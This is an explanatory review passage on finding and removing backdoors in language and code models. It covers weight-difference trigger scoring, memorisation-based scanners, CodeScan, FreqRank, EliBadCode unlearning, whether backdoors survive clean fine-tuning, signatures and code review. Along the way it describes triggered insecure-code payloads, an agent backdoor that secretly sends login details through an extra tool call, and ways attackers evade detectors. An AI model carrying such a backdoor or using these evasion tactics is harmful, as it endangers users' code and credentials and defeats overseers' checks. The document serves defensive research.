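An auditor with clean reference models can look for traces of the trigger in the weights. Khilar's method identified part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. It requires the original model and about five clean fine-tunes of it, which can be for an unrelated task. The auditor runs the original model once to find the vector $x_k$ that each token $k$ typically produces at a given layer, but never runs the suspect model.

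Let $\Delta W$ be the difference between one of the suspect's early weight matrices and the same matrix in a trusted reference. The length of the vector $\Delta W x_k$ measures how much the fine-tuning changed the network's reaction to that token. The method compares this length with the average $\mu_k$ and standard deviation $s_k$ for the same token among clean fine-tunes:

$$z_k = \frac{\lVert \Delta W x_k \rVert - \mu_k}{s_k}.$$

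Suppose the token "import" has a length of 9.0, with a clean average of 8.8 and a standard deviation of 0.4, while "lighthouse" has a length of 4.0, with a clean average of 2.0 and a standard deviation of 0.25. Although "import" has the greater length, its $z$ is only 0.5, compared with 8 for "lighthouse". The method computes $z$ at several places in the first layers and keeps each token's highest score.

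The same scores can flag a model as poisoned if its highest score exceeds any seen in clean models. Khilar at first got false alarms on 2 of 6 clean models. Both had been trained at a quarter of the usual learning rate, which made their weight changes unusually small. Rescaling each model's changes to a typical size removed both false alarms and still flagged every poisoned model in that test. Zero false alarms on six clean models is weak evidence, because it is compatible with a false-positive rate of up to about 39%. Community fine-tunes also differ in many ways besides learning rate.

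The method identified part of the trigger in 12 of 14 cases when the attacker left the first six layers untouched. It failed completely when the attacker kept the backdoor out of all the layers the method reads and disguised the gap. It also failed when the attacker penalised the score during training. In those models the trigger still ranked first at some individual place in the network, so an auditor who accepted ten candidates instead of one would have found it. Nobody has measured how many false alarms that would cause.

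Detectors can also become less reliable as models get larger. Khilar cites a different detector, which classifies LoRA adapters from their weights. Given a poisoned adapter and a clean one, it rated the poisoned one as more suspicious 100% of the time for models with 1.5 billion parameters, but only 65% of the time for models with 7 billion. Khilar's own models had fewer than 1.5 billion parameters and answered questions about capital cities instead of writing code.

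### Making the model leak its trigger

A defender with only the weights can't measure what changed, but may be able to recover some of the poisoned training data from them, because language models memorise parts of what they train on. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) use this memorisation to search for triggers without knowing the trigger or the payload in advance. Their scanner works in four steps.

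1. It gives the model only the formatting markers that normally come before a user's message and lets it continue. It does this with 510 different sampling settings, and the model often reproduces its fine-tuning examples.
2. It collects strings that recur in these outputs.
3. It places each string in front of a few ordinary prompts and scores the network's reaction.
4. It tests the ten best candidates on more prompts and flags the model if one of them changes the output enough.

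The score in the third step combines three signs of a trigger. In a poisoned model, the rest of the prompt has unusually little connection to the trigger in the attention layers, where a network combines information from different tokens. The model's usual answer also becomes less likely, and the model becomes more certain about what comes next. Entropy measures that last change. If the possible next tokens have probabilities $p_1, p_2, \dots$, it is

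$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

which is 0 when one token is certain and 1 when two are equally likely.

The scanner detected 36 of 41 poisoned models whose payload was a fixed sentence, and Bullwinkel and colleagues report no false positives on 13 clean models in that test. It also detected 5 of 6 models that wrote insecure code when the prompt stated a particular year. These models had 4 to 8 billion weights, so this is one of the more relevant results for code models.

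The insecure-code test can flag a clean model. It flags a model if a candidate string more than doubles the share of vulnerable answers on 20 coding prompts. Suppose a clean model writes vulnerable code on 10% of such prompts and does so twice in the comparison run. A harmless string would then produce five or more vulnerable answers about 4% of the time. With ten independent candidates, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 36%. Most of the actual detections were too large to be chance, since four of the five models wrote vulnerable code on 80–90% of prompts. But in one of those four, the successful string was a fragment of a function call that didn't resemble the trigger. Such a fragment might lead even a clean model to write vulnerable code, and only a test on a clean model could rule that out.

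The test also favoured the scanner, because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger. Attackers can use much less poison, which a model might memorise less thoroughly.

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise on a subtler backdoor, which activated when a prompt showed an obsessive interest in a fictional series. It found that only 1 of 512 freely generated samples had anything to do with the backdoor, and that sample wouldn't have activated it. The test used plain sampling, not the full scanner. Still, a trigger defined by meaning has no fixed string to leak, and neither does the code formatting in *Poison with Style*. When the payload was already known, Qin, Hua and colleagues could recover triggers defined by meaning for toy backdoors, but not in more realistic settings.

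A scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because parts of it often activate the backdoor too. In the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time, and *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that entirely different words could elicit the harmful response. Bullwinkel and colleagues acknowledge, however, that an attacker could make the trigger more specific with further training.

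### Scanning for repeated vulnerable code

Someone who can only query a model can look for the payload instead of the trigger. If the first token of the lighthouse model's fair-weather comment is already in the file, the model may finish the comment even without a lighthouse in the file. A scanner can therefore add each token in a vocabulary, one at a time, to a set of ordinary prompts and check whether the model produces the same output across them.

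An earlier scanner, BAIT, looks for identical wording, which works poorly for code. Harmless code is repetitive (almost any model will continue a list of months the same way), and a payload can appear with different variable names each time. *Detecting Data Poisoning in Code Generation LLMs via Black-Box, Vulnerability-Oriented Scanning* (Yan, Arora and colleagues, 2026) found that BAIT flagged 70% of clean code models.

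The scanner CodeScan compares the structure of a model's completions. The defender first chooses a weakness to look for and supplies 20 prompts that normally lead to secure code. CodeScan replaces names and values in the completions with placeholders and groups completions with the same structure, line by line. If 14 of 20 completions share one structure and the next largest group has 3, that structure is dominant. If there are four groups of 5, the entropy of the group sizes is at its maximum and CodeScan moves on to the next token. A language model then checks the dominant structures for the chosen weakness.

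Yan and colleagues tested CodeScan on 84 poisoned and 27 clean models, each with about 7 billion weights. The tests covered three weaknesses. CodeScan flagged all 84 poisoned models and recovered the correct vulnerable code from 81 of them. It also flagged 2 of the clean models (7.4%), but with so few clean models, the true rate could plausibly be from 1% to 24%. A scan took about an hour on average.

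That false-positive rate would be a serious burden on a public hub. If 10 of 10,000 fine-tunes were poisoned, a scanner with these rates would flag all 10 along with about 740 clean models, so only one flagged model in 75 would be poisoned. CodeScan shows the code it found, so a reviewer can dismiss some false alarms quickly. A flag could be harder to interpret if a clean model repeatedly writes vulnerable code, because the repetition doesn't prove that anyone planted it, though the user has reason to avoid such a model either way.

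CodeScan can miss any weakness that isn't on the defender's list. In one test, Yan and colleagues gave a model three differently written payloads for the same weakness, and the scanner found only two, though the third seldom worked as an attack. They also looked for an amount of poisoned data that would make the attack reliable but undetected, and didn't find one. But their attacker could only supply data, so they didn't test a model poisoner who changes the training procedure to evade the scan.

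### Finding the payload in a suspicious response

CodeScan needs a list of weaknesses, whereas FreqRank, from *Localizing Malicious Outputs from CodeLLM* (Borana, Liang and colleagues, 2025), starts with a prompt that may already contain the trigger. It inserts ten unrelated snippets into the prompt, one at a time, and collects the ten responses. Most of the response changes with the snippet, but the payload tends to stay the same. FreqRank then ranks the ten longest strings that the responses have in common by how many responses contain them.

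On prompts with the trigger, the payload ranked first 69% of the time and was in the top five 98% of the time. The user then has to recognise the payload, after which they can use the same ranking to find the trigger by looking for strings that the affected prompts share. Four prompts were enough, even when half of them didn't contain the trigger.

The paper's 4.1% "false positive rate" is how often the poisoned models activate falsely, not how often the detector is wrong. Borana and colleagues don't report how often FreqRank would flag a clean model. The ranking always returns some strings, so a reviewer could waste time on harmless ones. The automated version also inserts the suspected trigger into new prompts to check whether the suspected payload follows, but the reported success rates are only for the ranking.

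The payload in these tests was a fixed string that the model added to its answer. Borana and colleagues note that FreqRank might miss a backdoor that deletes a line instead. It would probably also work poorly against a payload that adapts to each program.

Defenders also have to examine an agent's actions, because a scanner that reads only its replies would miss an attack like the one in *SilentCall* (2026). In that attack, a poisoned agent gave the user the same reply with or without the trigger, but with the trigger it also sent login details to the attacker through an extra tool call.

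### Recovering a trigger in order to unlearn it

EliBadCode, the method of Sun and colleagues, combines detection with repair. It is for models that classify or search code, and the defender needs the weights and some clean examples. For a defect detector, it searches for a string $t$ that makes faulty code look sound when inserted into a variable or function name. If $s$ is a clean example, $s \oplus t$ the same example with the string inserted, $y$ the suspected target label and $\ell$ the model's loss, the search minimises

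$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell\big(f(s_i \oplus t),\, y\big).$$

A search like this can pick out the wrong string, because some strings cause even a clean model to make errors. Sun and colleagues observed that such strings work only in certain positions, whereas a real trigger works almost anywhere. EliBadCode therefore inserts candidate triggers where the model is least sensitive to changes. It also considers only tokens that are legal in names, which for Java reduces CodeBERT's vocabulary from 50,265 tokens to 15,838. Without this restriction, the method failed to find the trigger in a test on CodeBERT.

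After searching for the trigger, EliBadCode removes tokens that contribute nothing and retrains the model's last layer on clean examples. It adds the recovered trigger to a fifth of these but keeps their correct labels, so the model learns to ignore the trigger. This reduced the average success rate of one well-known attack on three defect detectors from 99.76% to 2.64%.

According to the abstract, the repair reduces accuracy by 0.01%, but the results table shows an average loss of about 1.2 percentage points, which is still small. The abstract's figure may be a proportion of 0.01 written as a percentage.

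EliBadCode's repair was also less complete in other tests. When triggers varied between examples, the attack still succeeded on 10–16% of triggered inputs after the repair. In code search, the attacks had moved snippets from the middle of the ranking to about the top tenth, and the repair moved them back only to about the top quarter. EliBadCode raised no false alarms, but the test included only six clean models, as did Khilar's. EliBadCode doesn't look for triggers outside names, such as in comments or formatting.

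Sun and colleagues also repaired StarCoderBase, a language model for code with 1 billion weights, but again on classification and search tasks. A defect detector has only two labels to try as the target, but it isn't clear how to choose targets for a model that writes code, which has no such list.

Locphylax (Lin et al., 2026) repairs a model without searching for the trigger. The defender adds known triggers so that the model represents the unknown backdoor and the known ones in a similar way, then trains it to respond normally. The average attack success rate fell to 4.41%, and ordinary performance stayed within 0.5% of the original. These results are for general language models, so they don't establish the effect on a code model's pass@1.

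### Does ordinary further training remove a backdoor?

Defenders need to recover triggers because further training on clean data does not reliably remove backdoors. The best-known evidence is *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024), which supplied the two tasks for the Haystack scanner. Hubinger and colleagues trained language models to write secure code when the prompt stated one year and insecure code when it stated the next. According to Bullwinkel and colleagues, the backdoors resisted three kinds of safety training: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, which uses prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. Adversarial training even made the backdoors harder to detect. They persisted most strongly in the largest models.

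Other experiments gave very different results.

| Poisoned models | Later training on clean data | Attack success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Small defect and clone detectors, in the EliBadCode tests | Fine-tuning on a tenth of the training set | 92–99% |
| Three large language models that classified film reviews, in Zhao and colleagues' study | Fine-tuning with a LoRA adapter | 93–100% |
| Small code encoders, poisoned so that the backdoor would survive | Fine-tuning by the user | 92% on average |
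| 7-billion-parameter agent, in Zhan and colleagues' study | Supervised fine-tuning | 20% |
| 30-billion-parameter agent, in the same study | Supervised fine-tuning | 7% |

Model size alone can't explain the differences. Larger models kept their backdoors better in *Sleeper Agents*, but the larger of Zhan and colleagues' two agents lost more of its backdoor.

How much the later training changes the model probably matters more. Sun and colleagues apparently used the same settings for clean fine-tuning as for their repair, which would mean that only the last layer changed. Zhao and colleagues trained only a small adapter. In both cases most of the poisoned network stayed as it was. The content of the training matters too, because clean examples never contain the trigger and so weaken the backdoor only if learning something else happens to disturb it. Training an agent on long tasks may disturb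 more of the network than training a classifier on a few more film reviews, although none of these studies compares the two directly.

Whether a backdoor survives fine-tuning also depends on how the attacker designed it. The code encoders kept their backdoors because the attacker had prepared them for later fine-tuning. A backdoor added without that aim may be more fragile.

Part of the disagreement could come from measurement. A fixed command or sentence almost never appears by chance, so the attack success rate of a backdoor that produces one can fall to zero. Insecure code can appear without the trigger. When Bullwinkel and colleagues first followed the *Sleeper Agents* recipe, their models wrote vulnerable code on 41% and 70% of prompts that didn't mention a year. If such a model wrote vulnerable code at the same rate with the trigger, the trigger would have no effect, but the rate might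 look like a surviving backdoor. The useful measure is the difference between the rates with and without the trigger, before and after the later training.

The defender in these experiments also knows the trigger, so can check whether the repair worked. Someone who doesn't know it could fine-tune a model, see normal behaviour and wrongly conclude that the backdoor has gone. Finding internal features that respond to the trigger doesn't necessarily show how to disable the backdoor. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models that switched language when a trigger appeared. It found features that identified triggered prompts almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the switch, whereas suppressing other features stopped it. This fits Khilar's result that restoring the inspected weights left the backdoor working.

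Clean fine-tuning is therefore a poor choice as the only repair, especially if it changes a small part of the model.

### Provenance and signatures

Some protections, such as a provenance record, work whether or not anyone finds the backdoor. The record lists the original model, the datasets, the training code and who ran each stage. Users can see whom they are trusting, and investigators can use it to find other models with the same origin. It also identifies the reference model that a method such as Khilar's requires. But a dishonest publisher can leave out the poisoned data or invent the whole record. Repeating the training could expose the lie, but large training runs seldom reproduce exactly the same weights, so a mismatch is only weak evidence that the record is false.

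A digital signature lets users confirm that a model's weights haven't changed since the publisher signed them. The publisher computes a short fingerprint of the weights and signs it with a private key. This would catch the attack that worried Schuster and colleagues, in which someone secretly swaps one weight file for another, at least if the attacker doesn't have the key. It would not catch a model that the publisher poisoned before signing, or one that an honest publisher unknowingly fine-tuned from a poisoned model. Users also need to check the signature on every adapter they load.

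Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious programs inside a model file from behaviour that a model has learned. An ordinary malware scan can find the programs but does not detect a learned backdoor.

### Checking the code and limiting the damage

Static analysis checks the code a model writes, so it works the same way whether a vulnerability came from an attacker, an ordinary model error or a programmer. It is well suited to familiar mistakes such as the weak encryption mode in Schuster and colleagues' experiments. It can miss flaws that depend on how several parts of a program interact, and an attacker can disguise even a familiar flaw. Yan and colleagues describe an earlier attack, CodeBreaker, that rewrote vulnerable code until it passed five common analysis tools.

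Language models can now detect many vulnerabilities disguised in these ways. Yan and colleagues collected 300 vulnerable samples, half disguised to evade analysis tools and half to evade both those tools and GPT-4. The table shows how many each model detected without being told which weakness to look for.

| Reviewer | Disguised from analysis tools | Also disguised from GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 36% | 12% |
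| GPT-5 mini | 95% | 95% |
| GPT-5.4 | 91% | 89% |

When the researchers named the weakness, the two newer models caught 98–100% of the samples. But every sample was vulnerable, so a reviewer that called all code unsafe would have scored 100%. The benchmark therefore can't measure how many false alarms these models would raise in a real project. The disguises also targeted an older model. The researchers later disguised a payload to evade GPT-5 itself, and CodeScan still recovered it, which is an encouraging result but only one case.

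Having a different model review the code makes more sense than asking the suspect model to check its own work, since the trigger may still be in the file. Human reviewers can notice when a change does something the task didn't call for, which a list of known weaknesses can't capture. But they have limited time, and the developers in Oh and colleagues' experiment seldom looked that closely.

Unit tests that send hostile input to the program can expose flaws such as database injection. But they cover only the attacks their author thought of, and if the suspect model writes both the code and the tests, the tests may omit the same attacks that the code fails to guard against.

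Logging an agent's tool calls adds to the protection that limited permissions give. In the *SilentCall* attack, the extra call would appear in the log even though the user saw a normal reply. Logs are less useful when the harmful step happens inside an approved action, such as a test script that makes its own network connection, because they may show only that the agent ran the tests.
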